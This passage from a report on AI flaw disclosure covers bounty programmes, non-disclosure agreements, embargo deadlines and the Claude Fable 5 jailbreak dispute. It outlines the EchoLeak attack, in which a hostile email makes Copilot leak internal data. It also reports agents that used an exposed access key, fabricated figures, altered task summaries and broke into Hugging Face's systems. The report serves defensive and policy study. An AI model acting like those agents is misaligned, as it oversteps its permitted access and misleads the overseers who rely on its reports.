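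At launch, Zhu and colleagues called the system a demo and said that it delivered reports to only a few organisations, which they did not name. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had advised on the design, but their staff do not necessarily handle its reports. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* identifies one of the connected systems as VINCE, CERT/CC's coordination platform. CERT/CC's experts will review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with affected companies. They can also issue CVE numbers.

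Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Security researchers warned the team that people might submit many near-copies of a report with slightly different prompts. FLARE-AI could then multiply the work of sorting them by sending each copy to ten organisations.

### What the developers' own programmes offer

A finder who reports directly to a developer has to accept that developer's terms, which differ widely even within one company. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty covers hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around its account controls. The bounty pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. It excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI runs a separate private programme for universal jailbreaks in biology (OpenAI, 2026). In July the company made that programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

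Anthropic has a similar split. It pays for jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it trains to block dangerous requests, but participants must apply, and Anthropic sets rewards with an internal rubric. Its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is open to anyone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the terms of both programmes and the position at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

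| Programme | What it accepts | Pay | Confidentiality | Telling other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents and other product abuse; no jailbreaks | Up to $7,500 | No terms in OpenAI's announcement | No terms in OpenAI's announcement |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks in biology, by application | $50,000, less for partial success | Non-disclosure agreement | Unclear |
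| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Jailbreaks of its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) topics, by application | Sliding scale | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks, from anyone | None | The finder may publish after agreeing the timing | Allowed |
| Google | Security flaws in AI products; no jailbreaks | Bounties for security flaws | Has a route to public disclosure | Google has its own process for sharing reports |
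| Meta | Security flaws; no jailbreaks | None for jailbreaks | No jailbreak programme | No jailbreak programme |
| SpaceXAI | Security flaws; an email address for model problems | None for model problems | No jailbreak programme | No jailbreak programme |

If OpenAI made the office assistant, the researcher would report the flaw to the Safety Bug Bounty, but her 23% success rate would be below its reproduction threshold. OpenAI may still reward flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The program excludes jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would find.

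The biology programme pays more and is much harder to win. In the April version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, entrants had to find one prompt that would get answers to all five test questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Only the first person to do this would receive the full reward, then $25,000. The agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication.

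Anthropic's terms for ordinary security flaws fall between those of its two jailbreak programmes. Its public bug bounty supports publication but asks finders not to tell anyone about a flaw until they have Anthropic's written confirmation. Its disclosure terms also allow researchers to report similar vulnerabilities in other companies' services. A finder can follow both rules by telling a rival about the flaw in the rival's product without mentioning the one in Anthropic's.

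These differences matter most to someone whose jailbreak works on several companies' models. If it gets dangerous biological instructions from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models, she might earn $50,000 from OpenAI, but its agreement could then prevent her from warning the other two companies. Before signing, she should ask for written permission to tell every affected developer.

### Whether the tests broke the rules

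Testing a model's safeguards usually means asking for things that its terms of service prohibit. Some companies also ban automated data collection or reverse engineering, and these bans, read strictly, could cover a benchmark with 2,000 runs. Stanford HAI reports that AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws.

American researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would stop bringing charges under the act for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. For example, someone testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical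 advice may not be looking for a security flaw.

HackerOne, which hosts reporting programmes for many companies, tried to fill this gap in January 2026 with a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, these companies promise not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work. HackerOne says the protection should cover good-faith work done before the finder submits a report, and that companies cannot withdraw it retroactively.

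The safe harbour still leaves several risks:

- **Companies that have not joined.** Adoption is voluntary. HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes, but each company has to choose the AI version.
- **Other companies' systems.** The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. If the office assistant runs on another developer's model, its vendor cannot authorise tests on that developer's behalf.
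- **Prosecutors and other third parties.** A company can promise not to sue, but it cannot bind the government. Its support may help a researcher if someone else sues, but doesn't prevent the lawsuit.
- **Suspended accounts.** The commitments that Help Net Security lists do not include keeping the researcher's account open.
- **Reports outside the programme's scope.** Joining does not widen the scope. A company can promise not to sue people who find jailbreaks and still decline to accept their reports.

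A company and a researcher may also disagree about what counts as good faith. HackerOne says the company should not decide this alone and that the two sides should look to common best practice if they cannot agree, but it does not name an arbitrator.

Rules about acceptable testing can also conflict with good measurement. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic's disclosure policy as allowing only actions "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a vulnerability exists. A single reproduced leak would meet that standard, so a cautious lawyer might consider the researcher's 2,000 runs excessive. Under a policy like this, she would be wise to first report the single failure, demonstrated using only accounts she owns, and ask for permission to run the benchmark.

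### The complaint about non-disclosure agreements

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued that existing disclosure arrangements fail people who find jailbreaks. Most developers have no programme for reporting jailbreaks. Those that do usually require a non-disclosure agreement, which can keep a finding secret indefinitely, even from governments and other affected developers. The developer also rates the finding's severity using a rubric that the finder normally cannot see.

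Barton-Cooper had already tried one of the alternatives in October 2025, when he sent a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave also tried Google's feedback tools, which let users flag an unsafe answer but not describe the method behind it or track what happens to the report.

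Barton-Cooper and Gleave think fear of lawsuits may contribute to companies' silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid recording its models' risks because victims could later use the records to show negligence. The incentive is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not show that any company ignored a report for this reason.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's evidence against the NDAs is stronger, because it comes from the programmes' own terms. During a traditional embargo, finders could still warn other affected parties in private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but they want finders to be able to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period, and to inform governments and other affected developers at any time. They also want an independent expert to hear appeals about severity.

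Both authors have a stake in the outcome. Barton-Cooper finds and reports jailbreaks, so he would benefit from better pay, public credit and fewer restrictions. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, could win work from an independent body that grades submissions. FAR.AI also depends on good relations with the developers that hire it, which gives him a reason to be careful with his accusations.

The complaint about NDAs is somewhat overstated, because a finder who rejects one can still report to CERT/CC or 0DIN. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that Anthropic's cyber programme doesn't require one either. But CERT/CC cannot make a developer reply, as shown by the developer statements missing from its 2025 note on two jailbreaks.

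### Why developers limit what they accept

Developers have reasonable grounds for some of these limits. A finder usually has to show the dangerous answers to prove that a biological jailbreak works, and an unrestricted programme would encourage strangers to produce and circulate them. This is a good reason to keep the prompts and answers secret, but secrecy about the jailbreak's existence is harder to defend once every affected company has fixed it. Even a general description can help attackers while other models are still vulnerable, but that is also a reason to let the finder warn the other developers.

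Jailbreaks often have no single fix. If a company pays a bounty for a jailbreak, someone may submit a reworded version the next week and expect another payment. Google points out that lasting repairs are difficult, which is a fair argument against paying for every variant. But reading a report costs much less than paying a bounty, and a company can learn from a jailbreak even if it cannot fully block it.

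The number of reports is the most practical concern. Millions of people can try to jailbreak a chatbot, and language models can write convincing reports of flaws that do not exist. Staff who have to sort through duplicates and minor reports, such as a chatbot telling a rude joke, may reach a serious report too late. OpenAI's biology programme limits this work by asking every applicant to attempt the same challenge, which makes entries easy to compare. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want programmes to run all year and cover many more kinds of harm, but they don't estimate how many staff this would require.

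A company could address all three concerns without requiring every finder to sign an NDA. It could accept short reports from anyone, request dangerous details only through a secure channel, and pay only for new and severe jailbreaks. Anthropic's cyber programme accepts submissions from the public and lets finders speak to Anthropic's rivals, although it covers one model and pays nothing.

### Proposals for an independent clearinghouse

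A clearinghouse would take reports from finders and pass them to every affected company, so that no single developer controlled the finding. Longpre and Appel's coordination centre would also set publication dates. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a body with wider duties, which would check the identity of people who submit jailbreaks, grade severity by a common standard, pay rewards from a fund supplied by the developers, and publish how long developers took to fix each model's flaws.

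CERT/CC already does part of this work for software and is extending it to AI through FLARE-AI. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement that lets its members share information about jailbreaks, but outside finders are not parties to it. In August 2026 a newer industry group proposed a confidential exchange for security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the group would analyse submissions and notify the parties concerned. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. In the US Congress, Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer have introduced a bill that would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database.

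Any central collection of working jailbreaks would be a tempting target for thieves. FLARE-AI partly avoids this risk by not storing reports, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would host shared data for training filters, so it would need much stronger security. The clearinghouse could reduce the risk by deleting full prompts once the affected companies had received them, but this would make later disputes harder to settle.

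Funding could also compromise the independence of a clearinghouse for AI flaws. Developers are the obvious source of money for rewards, but they would then be paying the organisation that grades their flaws and publishes their repair times. The clearinghouse would need CERT/CC's freedom to publish without the vendor's consent, and a developer that funded it could easily take that freedom away by threatening to withdraw the money after an embarrassing report.

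## When to publish and how much detail to release

Once the vendor has her report on the office assistant, the researcher has to decide how long to wait before publishing and how much to reveal.

### The 90-day custom and shorter deadlines

Many people who find software bugs give the vendor 90 days to fix them before publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularized this deadline after 2014. The finder announces the publication date at the start and keeps to it even if there is no patch. This gives the vendor time to write a patch and a reason not to delay. Finders who follow this practice assume that attackers are unlikely to find the same bug within the 90 days.

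Anthropic no longer assumes this about bugs its models find in other people's software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets new deadlines for reports it sends from 1 January 2027, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* compares them with the old ones.

| Situation | Old limit | New limit |
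|---|---|---|
| Critical or high-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |
| The maintainer has not replied, so Anthropic contacts an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days, or another 7 if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's judgment of a flaw's severity, so a maintainer who rates a serious bug as medium could get 45 days instead of 30.

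Anthropic says the old deadlines were based on the assumptions that people wrote the fixes and that a second finder was unlikely. Models now help write patches, and they increasingly find the same bugs as one another. If there is a 5% chance that someone else finds a bug in any 30 days, the bug has an 86% chance of staying secret for 90 days (0.95^3). If the 30-day chance is 30%, that falls to 34%.

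Some evidence suggests that rediscovery is increasing. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicate bug reports as in 2023, although part of the increase may come from a rise in reports of every kind. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that three of the company's published totals fell in November partly because many of its findings were duplicates of one another. Anthropic's models therefore find the same bug more than once, which makes it more plausible that an attacker's model would find it too.

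The evidence for faster fixes is weaker. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or 12%. Some of the reports were recent, and 3,225 were sent without an outside firm checking them, so those may include false alarms. But Help Net Security notes that some serious flaws were still unpatched after the 90-day limit. If maintainers cannot work faster, a 30-day deadline will mostly mean that bugs are published before they are fixed.

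Google instead times publication from the fix. It automatically publishes reports submitted on or after 1 December 2026 that earned at least $10,000, once at least 30 days have passed since the fix and seven since the reward. Finders can remain anonymous and propose edits. This is safer for users, but it puts no pressure on Google to fix flaws, because reports of unfixed flaws are never published this way.

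### EchoLeak, an AI flaw handled like a software bug

EchoLeak was a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's email and files. An attacker sent an employee one email containing disguised instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question and it read that email, its answer passed internal data to the attacker's server without the employee clicking anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past three safeguards. The flaw closely resembles the invented one in the office assistant, and Microsoft handled it much like a conventional bug.

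| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Aim Labs, a security research group, builds a working demonstration and reports it privately to Microsoft |
| 9 April | Microsoft reserves a CVE number |
| May | Microsoft fixes the flaw on its own servers |
| 11 June | Microsoft publishes CVE-2025-32711, and Aim Labs publishes its account |

The public waited between 131 and 161 days, depending on when in January Aim Labs reported the flaw. Under a strict 90-day rule, Aim Labs would have published before the fix, and anyone could have copied the attack. Microsoft found no evidence that attackers had used it in the meantime.

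Administrators normally use a CVE record to find out which version of a program to replace. EchoLeak's record, as shown by GCVE (2025), has no version number and is tagged as affecting a service that runs only on the vendor's servers, so customers had nothing to install. The record is still useful because it gives the flaw a common name, a date and a severity score.

EchoLeak's record has two severity scores, 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft judged that the damage spread beyond Copilot and slightly affected data integrity, but the database's raters disagreed on both points. In November 2026 the record's EPSS score, which is the predicted chance of exploitation within a month, was still 7%, although Microsoft had closed the flaw for every customer 18 months earlier.

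The fix also left the underlying weakness in place. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier prompt injection in the same product, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed in July. That attack also arrived by email and stole data from the mailbox, but the user had to click a link. Within about six months of that fix, Aim Labs had a version that needed no click. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. A CVE number therefore identifies one route of attack that a vendor has closed, and other attacks of the same kind remain possible.

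A jailbreak usually gets no CVE number. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, researchers report security vulnerabilities through a form and jailbreaks to a separate safety address. Without a shared identifier, a customer who reads about a jailbreak can't easily ask whether the developer has fixed it, and two researchers may use the same nickname for different prompts. Since a jailbreak can have thousands of wordings, a register could number techniques instead and list the model versions on which each one worked.

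### Flaws with no patch or several owners

Anthropic's new deadlines do not cover flaws that outsiders find in Claude. Anthropic will give the maintainer of an open-source library 30 days, but finders in its bounty program for jailbreaks on weapons topics may not publish without consent, even after a fix. The difference is partly reasonable, because a deadline can't force a repair that nobody knows how to make. Anthropic already negotiates a separate timetable when a software repair requires a change to an internet standard, and a model flaw that requires retraining is similar.

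A publication deadline can still be useful if the researcher commits to releasing less detail when it passes. Suppose the office assistant's vendor has no fix after 90 days. The researcher could announce that hostile emails can extract mail, without publishing an example of such an email, and customers could then disconnect the assistant from sensitive mailboxes.

Withholding full details after a patch is released gives users time to install it. This delay matters less for a hosted assistant because the vendor can protect everyone at once. After confirming the fix herself, the researcher could publish almost immediately, unless rival assistants have the same flaw.

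For a finding that affects several developers, the most relevant part of Anthropic's policy is its clause on patterns that affect many projects. Anthropic aims to notify every affected party, and give each what it needs to respond, before the finding becomes public. The clause sets no time limit, so the finder must decide how long to wait for the slowest developer. If eight developers each have a 90% chance of meeting a deadline, independently, all eight will meet it only 43% of the time. Waiting for everyone lets the least careful developer block publication, so it is probably better to set the same date for all of them and allow one short extension.

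Someone also has to coordinate disclosure. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites in June to give critical open-source projects a shared response team and a single disclosure procedure. For jailbreaks, the nearest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, which excludes independent finders.

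How long an embargo should last also depends on how hard the jailbreak was to find. Secrecy protects very little when a random search can find another one for about $58, as FAR.AI's did with Grok 4.5. If specialists needed months to find it, others are less likely to find it during a long embargo.

### How much to reveal

The researcher doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

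| What the finder releases | What outsiders can check | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including prompts, code and logs | The whole result, while the tested version is still running | A working attack |
| Redacted examples | Whether the account is plausible | Hints, which a skilled attacker may be able to complete |
| Totals only | Very little beyond the arithmetic | Knowledge of which systems and methods are worth trying |
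| Everything, after a delay | The whole result, but later, when the tested version may be gone | Little at first, then an attack that may still work elsewhere |
| Everything, but only to vetted people | Those people can rerun it, and everyone else has to trust them | Nothing, unless somebody leaks it |
| A cryptographic hash of the withheld report | Nothing until the release, and then that the finder already had that file | Practically nothing |

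Redaction meant to hide dangerous details can also hide that a finding is weak, as it did in the excerpt printed for the Scots Gaelic jailbreak. A finder who has to cut a dangerous answer short could ask an independent expert to read the full answer and state whether it would work.

Totals can hide many kinds of error. The benchmark that Shaw audited had other problems besides wrong success rates. Its developers had calculated their significance statistics from counts that they worked out from rounded percentages, and they had only placed their most important p-value in a range, without computing it. Readers could not have known this from the published percentages.

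Delaying the release of details works better for hosted AI products than for open-source software, because attackers can see from an open-source patch where the bug was. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model the CVE numbers of known flaws and references to the relevant code changes, and it wrote working attacks without further help. One of these took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Only the office assistant's vendor can see how the filter changed, so withholding the hostile emails keeps more information from attackers.

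Vetted access lets a closed group check a claim and protect its own members, but outsiders who run the same software remain exposed. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Mythos Preview to look for bugs, at first required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun letting partners share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible-disclosure standards. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, regulators had been pressing for this privately because the programme excluded most financial supervisors.

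For the office assistant, the researcher could publish her method, results and scoring program after the fix. She could give the emails to two independent laboratories, then release them publicly once rival vendors have had time to test their own products.

### Publishing a hash of a withheld report

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash, that changes completely if anyone changes even a comma in the file. The researcher could put her emails, tasks and logs in one file, publish its hash in March and release the file in September. Anyone could then recompute the hash and confirm that she had not altered the file since March.

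Committing to a file by publishing its hash depends on two properties. Nobody should be able to recover the file from its hash, which takes about 2^n guesses for a hash of n bits. The researcher should also be unable to prepare two different files with the same hash and choose between them later, which takes about 2^(n/2) attempts. For a 224-bit hash, these are 2^224 guesses and 2^112 attempts, both far too many to carry out.

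If a hashed file contains only a short, predictable sentence, a reader can discover it by hashing likely sentences until one matches, so the finder should add a line of random characters before hashing. A dishonest finder could also publish hashes of ten contradictory reports and reveal only the one that turned out to be right. Readers therefore need to know how many hashes the finder published and what became of each.

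Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview is a sound example of publishing hashes of withheld documents, but the hashes give its main claim little support. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in other people's software and that more than 99% of the flaws it found were still unpatched. They described some of the unpatched flaws in general terms, published 15 hashes, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those affected. They also acknowledged that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents and that the file "could be empty".

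The figure of thousands of flaws is an estimate, and the fifteen files are not evidence for it. Some of the files seem to come in pairs, a report and a working attack for the same bug, so the number of distinct finds may be nearer 12. For the estimate, Carlini and colleagues considered what would follow if the rest of the model's reports were similar to the 198 that contractors had checked. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of those. Outsiders also couldn't tell when the promised releases were due, because the deadlines were counted from private reports whose dates the post did not give.

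flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile blog post, complained that the model's 244-page system card had no list of CVE numbers, no breakdown by severity and no false-positive rate. Those are reasonable things to ask for, and hashes cannot supply them.

Anthropic has since published much of this on a dashboard. By November 2026, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them, although Anthropic had hired the firms. The dashboard's public ledger had 7,349 entries, each containing a hash of one finding's details. Anthropic says it never removes a hash, even when it withdraws the finding, which makes it harder to discard failures quietly. The dates are less reliable as proof because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared online. A sceptical reader would need an independent copy of the page.

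Publishing a hash of a finding before revealing the details is less useful for a jailbreak than for an open-source bug. Old versions of open-source programs remain available, so a reader can test the bug years later. A hosted model may be gone by the time the finder reveals the prompt. The hash would then prove that she had written the prompt by a given date, but not that it had ever worked. To show that it had worked, she could ask an independent tester to run the attack before the fix and include the tester's signed results in the hashed file.

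### The argument over openness

In 2019, AI researchers argued publicly about withholding their work when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2. OpenAI first released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. It then released larger versions in stages, and released the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and of withholding a model that academics needed to study. Two outside researchers had trained and released a model of the same size by August, so OpenAI delayed public access to such a model by a few months at most.

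The following year, Shevlane and Dafoe considered the availability of a defence and the chance of independent discovery, as well as whether attackers could use the knowledge and how easily a solution would reach everyone who needed it. By these criteria, the office assistant's flaw is a good candidate for detailed publication after a fix, because the vendor can restrict outgoing mail, the repair reaches every user at once, and other people would probably find the flaw anyway.

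The EchoLeak case is good evidence that defenders need details. Reddy and Gujral, at George Washington University, used Aim Labs' published account to work out which safeguard had failed at each step. They then proposed countermeasures, such as keeping outside email separate from internal documents in the model's input. They could not have done this from the CVE record, which describes the flaw in one sentence. Makers of other assistants can use the same analysis to check their own products.

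The main reply is that Aim Labs published after the flaw was fixed, whereas many model flaws have no lasting fix. Attackers can use a published jailbreak the same day, while a developer may need months to retrain its model. Quickly adding a filter for the published wording helps, but Nasr and colleagues showed that adaptive attacks easily get past such defences.

Much of this disagreement is about whether to publish the exact prompt. A description of how an attack works is very useful to defenders, and skilled attackers can often rebuild the attack from it. The prompt itself matters most to people who want to verify the claim and to attackers who couldn't have written it themselves. A finder can satisfy most legitimate readers by publishing the mechanism and giving the prompt to vetted testers. This approach is most worthwhile when the jailbreak would mainly help beginners.

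Publishing a redacted report may not remain a good compromise, because beginners can increasingly ask a model to fill in the missing parts. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious bugs overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. Access to that model was restricted, but redaction stops fewer attackers when attacks require less skill.

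### What developers publish about their own models

Developers face similar decisions about failures they discover themselves, and often nobody else knows there is anything to disclose. In early September 2026, outside researchers reported that they had found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German software wiki and traced the posts to OpenAI's agents. The researchers had reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

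On 16 September OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. In one case a model used somebody's exposed access key without permission, failed to find the figures it was looking for and made them up. In another, agents that were supposed to use only local files exchanged them through a public website. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and that it had often waited until it could combine several cases or add them to a system card.

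Any OpenAI employee can now flag a case of unexpected model behaviour, and safety and alignment staff decide what to do with it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish a straightforward case within six business days and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. The company sets no fixed time for complex cases.

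These targets are much faster than OpenAI's previous practice. OpenAI published the most recent of the six cases 38 days after discovering it, another after 69 days and three after 114, going by the discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Publishing faster doesn't shorten the time it takes to discover an incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one unauthorised upload to October 2025, and OpenAI apparently did not discover it until the following May.

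Rai reports in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* that OpenAI also plans to publish some cases before it has finished investigating or fixing them. Publishing this early would be reckless for a working jailbreak, but it is usually safer for misalignment. A report that a model concealed its mistakes during training gives an attacker little to copy, and other developers can start looking for the same behaviour.

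The framework is weakest for the most serious incidents. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that large investigations have no deadline, and that the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems, would have been handled as one. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. When other organisations are involved, security and legal duties take priority over prompt publication. That is fair to the victims, but a company could also use those duties as an excuse for delay.

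OpenAI warns that the six reports do not show how often misalignment occurs. They are demonstrations that OpenAI chose from its own models' failures. One report identifies 27 altered task summaries, but readers need to know how many summaries OpenAI checked to calculate a rate.

American law doesn't require even this much disclosure, according to Fortune (2026). Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events and that legislators should expand them. Since September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours, but it probably doesn't cover an agent that misbehaves during training. Until a law requires disclosure, OpenAI could make its choice of which cases to disclose easier to judge by publishing how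 many its employees flag each quarter and how many of those it discloses.

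## The dispute over the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, because of a jailbreak report that very few people had read. Officials, Anthropic and security experts then argued publicly about how serious the jailbreak was, but most of their audience could not check their claims.

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only a few partners in Project Glasswing could use it. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests.

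| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers have jailbroken Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models worldwide |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
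| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide with a new classifier |

### From a report to an export ban

Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and hosts its models for cloud customers. Amazon researchers found that certain prompts led Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Jassy then mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they encouraged him to take it to Bessent. Other press accounts date his conversation with officials to 12 June. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the government's request, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*.

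On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, an Anthropic source says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat.

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The requirement covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Lutnick apparently intended this. According to a Wall Street Journal account cited in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, he replied "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him that the model could not stay available under the order.

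Lutnick cited export-control law but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). An expert cited in teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* said the department had never used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

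### Who had read the report

Nobody appears to have published Amazon's report, though Amazon shared its findings with Anthropic and the government. A White House official quoted in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* said officials ran the findings past the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof". But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued that evening, that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

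Anthropic privately gave the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read the report. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (Willison, 2026).

Still, Anthropic chose Moussouris, and a second reader chosen by the government would have made her account more persuasive. She sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but officials did not trust her. Kahn (2026) reports an unnamed source's claim that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have contributed to the order.

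By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, an older line of Anthropic models. Fable refused a direct request for a security review but identified the flaws when prompted in other ways. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

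Anthropic added on 30 June that in one case Fable wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. In its 12 June statement, the company had mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Moussouris does not mention exploit code either, but a script that tests a fix may have to attempt the attack the fix should stop, so she and Anthropic may be describing the same thing.

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. About 100 security professionals signed it. Moussouris, who also signed, says her colleagues had not read the report. The letter is useful evidence of what security teams already do with other models, but not of what Amazon found.

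### What each side claimed

David Sacks, a White House adviser and formerly the administration's AI czar, set out the government's case in a post on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that the jailbreak defeated the guardrails between the public model and the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the administration then acted "reluctantly". He based his account on conversations with people inside and outside government and offered no test results.

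Other officials also seem to have thought the jailbreak reached Mythos. One told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos itself. Another said rival models were not a national security threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. That reasoning would justify strict control of Mythos, but it doesn't show that Amazon's prompts gave Fable's users the same capabilities.

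The government also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Financial Express notes that the evidence for this is unclear. Anthropic says officials never mentioned Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak.

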